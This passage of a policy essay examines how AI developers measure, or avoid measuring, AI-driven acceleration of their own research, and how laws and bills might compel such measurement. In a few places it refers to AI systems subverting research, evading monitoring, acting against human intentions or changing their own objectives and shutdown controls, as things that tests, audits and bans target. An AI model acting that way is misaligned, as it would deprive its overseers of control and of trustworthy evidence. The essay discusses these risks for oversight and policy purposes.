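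| Late September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | Acceleration of at least 1.5 |
| November 2 | Share-offering document, first amendment | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | METR's assessment | Acceleration of about 2 |
| November 9 | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| November 10 | Share-offering document, second amendment | Anthropic has met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress |

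METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, the date the August risk report covers, but Zinner reports that most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not. By early November, Cotra had concluded from METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy together that the company had already crossed the threshold.

Some of this disagreement is about dates, since the pace may have differed between July and October. The rest comes from judging whether an imprecise quantity falls above or below an exact threshold. If normal progress is 10 points a year, an acceleration of 1.97 is 19.7 points and the threshold is 20. METR's interval for the later estimate runs from 15 to 28. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that Anthropic could have informed readers better by saying "roughly two" instead of "less than two".

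The estimate also depends on the baseline. METR used the average pace between March 2024 and October 2025, while Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained pace without significant help from AI. If Anthropic sustained a faster pace than METR's average before AI helped much, the acceleration under the policy is smaller than 1.9. If AI was already helping during 2025, METR's baseline is too high and the true acceleration is larger.

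The clause about AI's contribution requires only that AI plausibly produce a substantial part of the doubling, not all of it. METR's figure of 80 per cent clearly meets that requirement. People could argue about whether Tadepalli's figure of 40 per cent or so is "substantial", though most would probably accept that it is.

Anthropic resolved the question on November 10 by relying on its expectations. Benchmark results describe research that a company has already done, so a developer that waits for them will recognise an acceleration late. Anthropic had already done so, through inability rather than strategic ignorance. In its original filing, on October 26, it warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened.

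A threshold based on expectations avoids the delay but is hard for anyone else to check. Anthropic has not named the future models it means, or said how much acceleration it expects from them or when. METR saw some of the forecasts but could not publish them. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so an important statement about safety reached the public through a document for investors. Companies can be liable for misleading investors in such documents, which may be why some of Anthropic's most candid statements appeared there.

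### What Anthropic stood to lose

The generous reading is that Anthropic came close to its own threshold and examined its speedup more closely. No law required it to invite METR, which could have found a larger acceleration than the company had admitted, and more or less did. Anthropic let METR publish that finding in the month Anthropic hoped to sell its shares, and announced five days later that it had met the threshold. If fear of the result were enough to stop developers from measuring, Anthropic would probably have put the work off until after the share offering.

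But the figure was also good news for some readers. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the October filing that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. For investors who accept that plan, an independent finding that progress has doubled, mostly because of AI, is close to proof that it works.

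Anthropic also risked less than it might seem. Its private risk report already implied an acceleration of 1.97, so it had a good idea of what METR would find. The company had written the threshold, kept the consequences of crossing it mild, and could remove sensitive evidence before anyone outside METR saw it. In the inequality, V was high and L was low, and the economic model predicts that a developer in that position will measure. Anthropic's conduct fits that prediction, so we can't infer from it how the company would behave if crossing the threshold automatically halted its training runs.

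Crossing the threshold may have had larger consequences for Anthropic than its policy requires. On November 30 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The policy did not require the pause, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which also proposes principles for legislation. A month earlier, by Mowshowitz's reading, the company had told investors that it would host outside evaluators but would not slow down on its own.

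If Anthropic paused because of what it had learned about its speedup, then learning this delayed its products, and other developers will have noticed. But the company chose the pause and can lift it when it likes. A pause on general release also doesn't by itself prevent the company from using a new model for its own research, which is where the speedup comes from.

The same freedom limits what outsiders can expect from future measurements. Now that it has met the threshold, Anthropic plans to have an outsider review its risk reports on the safeguards it has promised. This commitment is useful, but the policy still allows redactions, and Anthropic has no legal duty to repeat the invitation that gave METR eleven weeks of access.

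## Laws and bills on reporting AI research automation

Anthropic voluntarily let METR measure its acceleration. The rules on advanced AI in California, New York and the European Union don't require any developer to do the same, but several American bills from late 2026 could lead to similar measurements. A law could encourage strategic ignorance if it places a lighter burden on a developer that hasn't measured its speedup than on one that has.

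### Rules already adopted

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally. They must also send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (CalOES) a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of the risks from internal use.

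A developer might have to mention a large speedup in one of these summaries if it has found one, but it has nothing to mention if it has never estimated its speedup. Even a developer with an estimate could argue that the figure doesn't belong there, because the law defines a catastrophic risk by its outcome, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Faster research could make such an incident more likely without itself being a catastrophic risk.

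SB 53 also requires a developer to follow its own framework. If a developer commits in its framework to measuring speedup every quarter, the state can fine it for missing a measurement. A developer whose framework doesn't mention speedup can't be fined under this requirement for not measuring it, so a cautious lawyer would advise leaving speedup out.

Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These deadlines don't apply to a doubling in the pace of research, which isn't an incident under the law. They are a natural model for a future rule on speedup, but if that rule's deadline also ran from discovery, a company that never discovered its speedup would never have to report it.

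SB 53 therefore places a lighter burden on developers that haven't measured, though the difference is small. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and CalOES can't stop a company from using a model on the basis of one. Few developers would give up a useful measurement to avoid such a mild duty.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, does much the same. In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing its text with SB 53's wording, according to Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline*. The final law follows California's closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has since enacted its own law on safety frameworks and incident reporting. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws.

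The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) comes closer to requiring a measurement. Developers sign it voluntarily, as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have, and can then use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. When signatories identify serious risks, they must consider a model's ability to automate AI research. If a signatory identifies such a risk, it must evaluate the model and report the results to the European Commission's AI Office. It must also estimate when it will have a model that reaches the next level of risk.

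A signatory can't avoid this work by saying it has no data, and breaching the underlying Act can bring a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. But the Code covers what a model can do, not how much it speeds up the company's work. A model could do very well on a test of research tasks but barely speed up the company's progress, because computing power is limited. A developer could therefore evaluate every model thoroughly and still not know how much faster its own research has become.

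### When avoiding knowledge counts as knowledge

If a duty begins when a developer learns something, a court might not accept deliberate ignorance as an excuse. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts treat people as knowing a fact if they strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided confirming it. The doctrine comes from criminal law, where a typical case involves a courier who suspects that a suitcase contains drugs and avoids opening it.

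The US Supreme Court applied it to a civil case in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). SEB, a French company, held an American patent on a deep fryer. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company owned by Global-Tech, bought one of the fryers in Hong Kong and copied everything except its cosmetic features. The fryer carried no American patent markings because SEB had made it for sale abroad. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its design infringed any patents, but didn't tell him that it had copied SEB's product. He found no infringement, and Pentalpha supplied its fryers to companies that sold them in the United States.

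SEB accused Pentalpha of inducing those companies to infringe its patent. Inducement is unlawful only if the accused company knew about the infringement. The Court ruled against Pentalpha by eight votes to one. It held that a defendant is wilfully blind only if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Ignoring a known risk or failing to be careful enough does not qualify.

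An AI developer could meet both conditions. Suppose a law requires a developer to report once it knows that its progress has doubled. An analyst drafts an estimate of 2.2, and an executive cancels the final checks so that the company never has an official figure. The executive already believes that the company has probably crossed the threshold and has acted to avoid confirming it, so a court could treat the company as knowing.

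The doctrine is much less likely to apply to a company where nobody has proposed an estimate. Its engineers may notice that their work is going faster, but that is much weaker than believing that the company's models are improving twice as fast. It is also hard to call the lack of a study a deliberate step if there is no record of anyone deciding against one.

A rejected proposal falls between these cases. If a manager turned down a study because of the reporting law, that looks deliberate, but someone would still have to prove to a court what the manager believed, perhaps from hiring plans or chip orders. A suspected 90 per cent chance of a doubling probably counts as a high probability, but 40 per cent probably doesn't. The doctrine is therefore most useful against developers that are nearly sure they have crossed the threshold, which are also the ones with most to lose from measuring.

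A developer might also argue that there was no definite fact to avoid learning. SEB either had a patent or it didn't, whereas METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. A law would weaken this defence by specifying the quantity and how to calculate it. Even then, a court could only punish the company for failing to report, probably years later, and couldn't recover data from surveys the company never ran.

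Patent law also shows how ordinary strategic ignorance can become. American lawyers have long advised engineers not to read other companies' patents. A company can infringe a patent without knowing about it, but a court may triple the damages if the infringement was wilful, which generally requires knowledge of the patent. If the ordinary damages are $10 million, an email from an engineer discussing the patent could help raise them to $30 million. The public loses too, because patents are published partly so that other engineers can learn from them.

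Courts have disagreed about whether a policy of not reading patents amounts to wilful blindness. In 2019 a federal court in Texas allowed a claim against the electronics company HTC to proceed, partly because HTC allegedly had such a policy, but other courts have been more reluctant. A company can defend the policy by pointing out that there are millions of patents and that reading them takes time. An AI developer would find it harder to defend a policy against estimating its speedup, because that is a single quantity the company has obvious reasons to want to know.

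### Reports that lead to limits

A duty to report deters measurement more if the report can lead to restrictions. In the earlier example, measuring brought the developer a net gain of 25. If reporting a crossing led only to paperwork and awkward questions, a loss of 20, the developer would measure even if it were certain of a crossing. If the report also triggered a limit on its research, raising the loss to 100, the developer would measure only if it thought the chance of a crossing was below one in four.

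Many of the new proposals include limits because their supporters want to slow AI development as well as observe it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines "pacing the frontier" as moderating when developers in a country, or worldwide, build AIs above a given level of capability. It responds to an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support the development of tools for pacing.

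A law could cap the computing power that every large developer may use for research, regardless of what the developer finds about its own speedup. A company that measured its speedup would then face the same cap as one that didn't. The law could also encourage measurement by starting with a strict cap and relaxing it for developers that show their progress is slow. That would be an adverse presumption. Developers that honestly can't produce a good estimate would stay under the strict cap, which is the usual drawback of such a presumption.

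A general cap also slows even companies whose research is barely accelerating, so lawmakers might prefer to base limits on measured speedup. They would then need a way to get the measurements from companies that expect to be worse off if they provide them.

Passing a reporting law now and leaving limits for later would not fully remove developers' incentive to avoid measuring their research speedup. Even if the reporting law is mild, developers can foresee that their reports may be used to justify stricter laws. Legislators already have bills before them to restrict automated research, and an alarming figure sent to CalOES under SB 53 could become an argument for passing one.

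### The federal bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills on advanced AI before the US Congress in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run a system of evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Any bill that hadn't passed by January would have to start again in the new Congress.

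Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It is also the only one with sponsors from both parties. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline in November and a discussion draft soon afterwards. The draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

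The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. The limits could instead apply to "inputs to the development of frontier models", which would include computing power. CAISI could also require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

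If CAISI imposed a growth limit and made companies prove compliance, a company couldn't do so without measurements of the growth. If CAISI had to prove a breach instead, a company might still gain by not measuring. The evaluators would reduce that gain by testing each new model before internal use, which would produce a series of scores whether or not the company wanted one.

How CAISI expressed the limit would also affect what evaluators had to measure. If the limit were a hypothetical 20-point annual rise in a capability index, evaluators could check it by comparing this year's models with last year's. If the limit were twice the pace before AI helped much with research, they would also need scores for older models and would have to agree on which years to use as the baseline. Neither limit would require anyone to estimate how much of the growth was due to AI, which is the hardest part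 of measuring a research speedup. But a government that wanted to know whether AI was driving the growth would still need that estimate.

Limits on inputs are easier to check because companies already keep records of their computing. They are also easier to get around, because a developer that finds a way to train models with half the computing power can stay within the limit while its models improve faster than before.

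The human oversight clause would require different evidence, such as how many code changes humans review. Google has already published a similar figure, so at least one developer can produce one. If the clause were poorly written, a company could satisfy it by having engineers approve changes they hadn't read.

The draft's timetable could itself discourage developers from measuring their speedup. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the emergency power as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". A large speedup alone might not meet that test, but it could strengthen the case for an order. Until the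 other measures took effect, a developer could give the government a reason to act by measuring its speedup, but would face no penalty for not measuring it. Bringing the testing requirements forward would close this 18-month gap.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model, and relies on independent verification organisations to evaluate the models. Schiff had argued in September for independent monitors at every AI company, and *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) described their job as evaluating and reporting risks. Licensing gives the regulator leverage because it can refuse to approve a model until the developer supplies any missing information. The European rule of "no data, no market" works in the same way. However, if the Act requires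 approval only for release, a developer that uses its models internally first could accelerate its research rapidly before it had to answer any questions.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. It also relies on independent verification organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards. What the verifiers had to examine would largely determine whether a developer could remain ignorant of its speedup. If no standard mentioned speedup, they could approve a developer that had never measured it.

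The size of the fines would matter too. In June 2026 Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, who co-led the original FRONTIER Act, released a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. It allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, while the state laws cap liability at between $1 million and $3 million, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares the draft with the state laws.

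Suppose a developer thinks a measurement has a 40 per cent chance of revealing a crossing, and expects that reporting one would delay a product and cost $500 million. The expected cost of measuring is then $200 million. A $3 million fine for failing to measure would hardly affect the decision, but a fine of $1 million a day would match that cost after 200 days. Neither fine would have any effect unless the law made failing to measure a violation.

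### A ban on self-improving models

Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would go further than the other federal proposals. It would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and a new agency has approved the activity. The agency would license the training and deployment of models, and independent auditors inside every leading AI company would report directly to it. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, describes the plan from a summary Khanna gave CNBC in September.

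A ban makes an unwelcome finding very damaging to a developer. It also requires someone to decide when a model is improving itself. AI already writes most of the code at some developers, but people still choose much of the research direction. A developer that carefully measured how much of its research was automated could produce the evidence for shutting that research down. Without such measurements, it could insist that AI only assisted its staff, as New York employers declared that their hiring software only assisted recruiters.

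The auditors are the plan's main protection against this, provided they can order measurements as well as inspect what already exists. Criminal penalties for employees who disable logging would help preserve the by-product data. Employees who knowingly deployed an unauthorised system would also face prosecution. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, a court could treat an employee as having known that a system needed approval if they strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided asking.

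### California's monthly computing reports

On December 7, 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act in California, with Attorney General Rob Bonta among its sponsors. The bill would require large developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. Independent evaluators would verify the reports. The bill would also cap the computing power used to build more capable systems, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

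Under California's bill, CalOES could set the limits on computing power, require that a minimum share of computing go to reducing risks, and delay or restrict a company's internal use of models that automate AI research. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) adds that the bill targets the five fastest-moving labs and that CalOES would adjust the caps every quarter.

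The reports leave little room for strategic ignorance because they use records that developers already need. Any company that spends billions of dollars on computing has to know roughly where it goes. A developer could still classify its computing in a way that favors it. For example, if it trains a model to find security flaws and the model also gets better at research, it might record the whole project as reducing risk. Verification is more useful against this than against a company that has no data, because the evaluators can inspect the individual projects.

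Data on how much computing a company uses for research doesn't measure how much AI speeds up that research. Two companies could each use 60 per cent of their computing for research while one progressed at its normal rate and the other at three times that rate. If the law required only computing data, their reports would look the same.

Two parts of the bill could put a lab at a disadvantage for having a speedup estimate. The state would need a way to decide which five labs are moving fastest. If it used the labs' own estimates, each lab would have a reason to produce a low one or none. Public benchmark scores would be harder to manipulate, but they would not cover models that a company uses only internally, and such models raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration.

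CalOES would also have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options before restricting a company. These requirements would protect developers from arbitrary orders. But if a finding required evidence that AI was accelerating a company's research, a developer without such evidence would be harder to restrict. The EPA had the same problem with chemical tests before 2016. California could avoid it by requiring findings only for restrictions, so that CalOES could order a measurement without one.

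Also on December 7, California lawmakers announced a package that includes emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, as KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports. Like Khanna's ban, a moratorium would raise the question of who has to show that a model is improving itself.

### Auditors and a government measurement centre

The White House has moved faster than Congress. In October 2026 it announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The force has since given leading developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

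Hiring an auditor doesn't by itself produce a speedup figure. METR took eleven weeks to assess Anthropic with the company's cooperation, so a developer that hired an auditor in December could hardly have a comparable result by the deadline. More importantly, an auditor who only checks a company's existing safety claims may find none about speedup. The auditor's instructions would need to include measuring speedup, or at least reporting that the company hadn't measured it.

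OpenAI's policy blueprint would have a government centre measure recursive self-improvement. This would take the decision to measure away from the developer, which is the most direct answer to strategic ignorance. The centre would still depend on developers for internal test scores, computing records and access to staff. If it could only request these, a developer could refuse and remain about as ignorant as before. A centre with the power to demand them could calculate a speedup that the developer had never estimated.

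### How the rules and proposals compare

The last column of the table covers only research speedup. Some of these rules heavily burden developers that fail to measure other things.

| Rule or proposal | Trigger | Compulsory measurement | Verification | Consequence | If speedup is unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developer's size; discovery of an incident | Own risk assessments, with no set method | No compulsory outside audit | Summaries to CalOES; fines for violations | Slightly lighter burden |
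| RAISE Act (New York) | Much the same, with a 72-hour incident deadline | Much the same | No compulsory outside audit | Reports to the state; fines for violations | Slightly lighter burden |
| EU Code of Practice | Signing the Code | Model evaluations for the risks identified | AI Office and, in many cases, outside evaluators | Possible fines under the AI Act | Lighter burden, though model tests still apply |
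| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Internal use or release of a model | Government tests; growth measures if CAISI sets limits | Government evaluators inside companies | Blocked models; possible limits on growth | Little advantage once testing begins |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Planned release of a model | Evaluation before approval | Independent organisations | No release without approval | Depends on what approval requires |
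| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Development of advanced models | Evaluations without binding safety standards | Independent organisations | Government may block dangerous models | Lighter burden unless evaluators require an estimate |
| Keeping Human Control of AI Act (California bill) | Being a large developer | Monthly computing use | Independent evaluators | Computing caps; limits on internal use | Lighter burden if limits require evidence of speedup |
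| Human Control Over AI Act (planned) | A model that improves itself | Audits and tests set by a new agency | Auditors inside companies | Ban until approved; criminal penalties | Depends on who must prove self-improvement |
| White House deadline | Being a leading developer | Depends on the auditor's instructions | External auditors | Auditor hired by December 31 | Depends on the auditor's instructions |
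| OpenAI's blueprint | Government decision to measure | Recursive self-improvement | Government centre | Government learns the result | No advantage if the centre can demand data |

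## What a compulsory measurement protocol would have to specify

Few of these rules and proposals would clearly oblige a developer to estimate its research speedup. A law that did so would have to define an adequate estimate, or developers could comply with a poor one. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics that a protocol could draw on. Some track how far AI has taken over research, and others the pace of progress or how well people oversee the work.

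The table takes the metrics that Chan and colleagues group by collection method and regroups them by how easily a company could avoid having them.

| Metric | Kind of data | What it reveals about speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Number and performance of researchers | By-product | Little, since hiring also depends on budgets and strategy |
| Computing power used for each activity | By-product | How much computing AI agents use, but not what they achieve |
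| Capital share of research spending | By-product | Whether computing costs are outgrowing other costs |
| List of actions AI may take without approval | By-product | How much the company lets AI do alone |
| Computing needed to reach a given test score | Mostly by-product | How fast methods improve, whatever the cause |
| AI's scores on research tasks | Deliberate, though developers already publish many | What AI could do in principle |
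| Tests for misaligned behaviour | Deliberate, though developers already publish many | Nothing directly |
| Trials comparing people, AI and the two together | Deliberate | How much AI helps with particular tasks |
| Staff surveys | Deliberate | How much faster people think they work |
| Tracking of researchers' time | Deliberate | Which tasks people have handed over |
| Reviews of defects in AI's work | Deliberate | Whether the extra output is sound |
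| Surveys of AI's part in major decisions | Deliberate | Whether AI has moved beyond routine work |
| Records of AI trying to subvert research | Deliberate | Nothing directly |
| Tests of whether oversight would catch sabotage | Deliberate | Nothing directly |

### What the unavoidable data leave out

The capital share is the easiest metric to require, because companies already track research spending for their budgets and taxes:

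capital share = computing costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100

A developer that spends $6 billion on computing for research, $3 billion on staff and $1 billion on everything else has a capital share of 60 per cent. If computing costs rise to $12 billion the next year and nothing else changes, the share rises to 75 per cent. That increase could come from AI agents taking over a lot of research, from a bigger training run, or from a doubling in the price of computing. If agents instead made the researchers so productive that the company doubled all three budgets, the share would stay at 60 per cent.

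Headcount is just as ambiguous. A company may need fewer researchers as AI takes over their work, but until AI can do the whole job, each researcher may become more valuable and the company may hire more of them.

Figures on how much of the work AI does are more informative, though they don't give a speedup either. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude led 26 per cent of its research and development work in August 2026. Claude leads a task if it does most of it from a general request while a person supervises. If Claude did that 26 per cent instantly and left the rest unchanged, the work would go 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. The true speedup could be much higher, because AI also collaborates on most of the other work. It could be lower if Claude leads many tasks that nobody would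 otherwise have done.

Chan and colleagues point out that the degree of automation can fail to track the speed of research progress. If AI did everything except choose the direction of research, most metrics would show heavy automation, but people would still limit the pace of progress. Automating that last task could then speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics.

The data most useful for measuring speedup exist only if someone decides to collect them, while those that are hardest to avoid collecting are the least useful. The main exception is the amount of computing needed to reach a given test score. It tracks progress directly, and a company can partly work it out from old training runs, but it doesn't show how much of the progress is due to AI.

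### Why honest measurement is hard

The most direct way to measure AI's effect is a randomised trial. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes one that METR ran with 16 programmers. They completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent. Afterwards they believed it had saved them 20 per cent, but they had taken 19 per cent longer with AI than without it.

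The AI tools in that trial are long outdated, so the slowdown is not evidence of AI's effect today. The programmers' mistaken beliefs still matter, because a staff survey is among the cheapest ways for a developer to comply with a measurement mandate.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. AI appeared to cut the time spent on tasks by 18 per cent for people from the first trial and by 4 per cent for new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR (2026) concluded that the data were unreliable and that the true speedup was probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had made this worse by cutting the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks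 METR assigned to be done without it. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or giving everyone the same tasks. It could also have each programmer use AI for all of their tasks or none of them. Programmers then couldn't hold back particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to join, and the trial would be less likely to detect a real effect.

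A developer could order its employees to take part in a trial where they do some tasks without AI, but the trial takes more working time as AI becomes more useful. If they do a share f of their tasks this way, and AI would make those tasks s times as fast, the trial increases their total working time by a fraction f × (s − 1). With 5 per cent of tasks in the trial, the increase is 15 per cent if AI makes work four times as fast and 45 per cent if it makes work ten times as fast. The developer can include fewer tasks, but this makes the estimate less precise just as the speedup becomes large enough to matter.

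The no-AI baseline is also disappearing. Researchers who rely on AI may get worse at working without it. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers who used AI to learn a new software library were then worse at reading and debugging code. If this happens at an AI company, its measured speedup will rise even if its AI doesn't improve. Someone who gives up AI for an afternoon also still works with code, tools and colleagues that depend on it, so the trial can't recreate a company without AI.

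### Separating AI from everything else

A regulator can do without the missing comparison by comparing today's progress with past progress, but it then has to work out why progress has changed.

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) uses a measure called effective compute, which counts better methods as if they were additional computing power. A model has four times the effective compute of its predecessor if it uses twice the computing power and its methods need half as much for the same result, or if it uses four times the computing power with the same methods. Computing records would usually distinguish these cases, but not perfectly, because some methods work better at larger scale. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at one scale and 26 times as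 efficient with 30 times as much computing power. A company that only buys more chips can therefore seem to have improved its methods.

The regulator must then estimate how much of the improvement in methods came from AI and how much from extra staff, extra experiments and good ideas. Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had accelerated on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. These models improved two to three times as fast as others. OpenAI released the first of them in 2024, when AI could do far less of the research than it can now, so a doubling in the pace of progress doesn't prove that AI caused it.

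Starting from labour uplift raises the same problem, because experts disagree about how much uplift would double progress. Redwood Research puts it at about 5 and understands the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to imply about 8, while Anthropic's statement in April implied about 40. A law that set a threshold in labour uplift would have to choose one of these conversions or explain why uplift matters in itself.

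### A metric that developers can make look worse

Companies usually try to make their models score well, but a developer that wanted to report a small speedup would have an incentive to make them score poorly. A recent proposal illustrates how it might do this.

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. This measure has remained useful while many benchmarks have become too easy. Pachocki published loss figures for 13 OpenAI models, measured on a fixed set of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the logarithm of the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly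 seven times as fast.

METR's main estimate for Anthropic, based on a capability index, was 1.9. The two companies may differ, but the estimates also use different scales, and there is no agreed way to convert a fall in loss into a gain in capability. A law that referred only to "twice the rate of progress" would let a developer choose the scale that gives the smaller number.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that it misses progress from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. A limit on loss would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before its o3 model, because GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, even though it scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index and o3 scored 149.

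Kaplan also warns that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without making the model less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) remark in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, which would make it bad at predicting ordinary text. A limit on loss would also encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against human intentions. Anthropic also pointed out that developers could use the delay to find better ways of training models, as Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

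Even two honest companies can report figures that aren't comparable. Developers often average a model's loss over tokens, the pieces into which the model divides text. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If two models have the same total loss of 120 on a passage, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their average losses are 1.2 and 0.8. Averaging over characters would solve this particular problem.

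Kaplan would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Several measures are harder to manipulate than one, because a trick that lowers one score may not change the others. The regulator could also keep some test questions secret and have its own evaluators run the tests, since a developer could get a low score by giving its model too little time or poor tools. The evaluators would still need the company's staff to help them get the best out of an unfamiliar model, so the staff could still lower the score by putting in little effort.

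### Who has to measure, and what counts

The easiest way for a company to avoid a measurement mandate is to claim that it isn't covered. In New York, employers could exempt themselves by describing their hiring software as a minor aid. A rule that applied only to companies engaged in recursive self-improvement would invite similar arguments. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether it would count as recursive self-improvement to use a coding agent to improve a training pipeline, or to let an agent run experiments and select the best results.

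A threshold based on computing power would require every company above it to measure its research speedup, whatever the company says about its use of AI. A company could still avoid the requirement by moving work to another company's computers, which Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, list among the loopholes that worry them most. The rule should therefore count rented computing and subsidiaries, and include models that a company uses only internally.

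Companies could still mislabel their work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would count doubtful projects as capabilities research because they consider it better to include harmless work than to exclude work that speeds up AI. Dean and Larsen propose that companies also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 excluded projects, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a company had mislabelled 10 per cent of the excluded computing, the sample would have a 96 per cent chance of containing at least one mislabelled project. If it had mislabelled 2 per cent, the chance would be 45 per cent. An auditor would still have to recognise the mislabelling from the project's description.

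### Fixing the baseline

A fixed baseline stops a company from claiming it has no earlier pace to compare with. The law could name a period, such as 2024 and the first half of 2025, and require developers to preserve their models from that time and run them on each new set of tests. Developers too new to have such models could use an industry average.

The company could still manipulate the scores of the old models. Suppose its best score rose from 100 to 120 over a two-year baseline and then to 140 in the following year. The pace doubled from 10 points a year to 20. If the company then finds a better way to run the model that scored 120 and raises its score to 124, the old pace becomes 12 points a year and the new one 16. The four extra points reduce the measured acceleration from a factor of 2 to 1.33.

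An improved score might be legitimate, so the protocol should require the same effort and tools for old and new models and ask for the results of every attempt. Even then, old models may not work well with modern tools, which would make the old pace look too slow and the acceleration too large.

### Who measures, and how often

A developer that measures its own speedup can choose a weak instrument or an analysis that produces a convenient result. An outsider has less reason to do so, but METR could examine Anthropic only because Anthropic invited it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. A mandate could require every developer to grant this access and let the regulator assign the evaluators, so a company couldn't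 replace one who found a large speedup.

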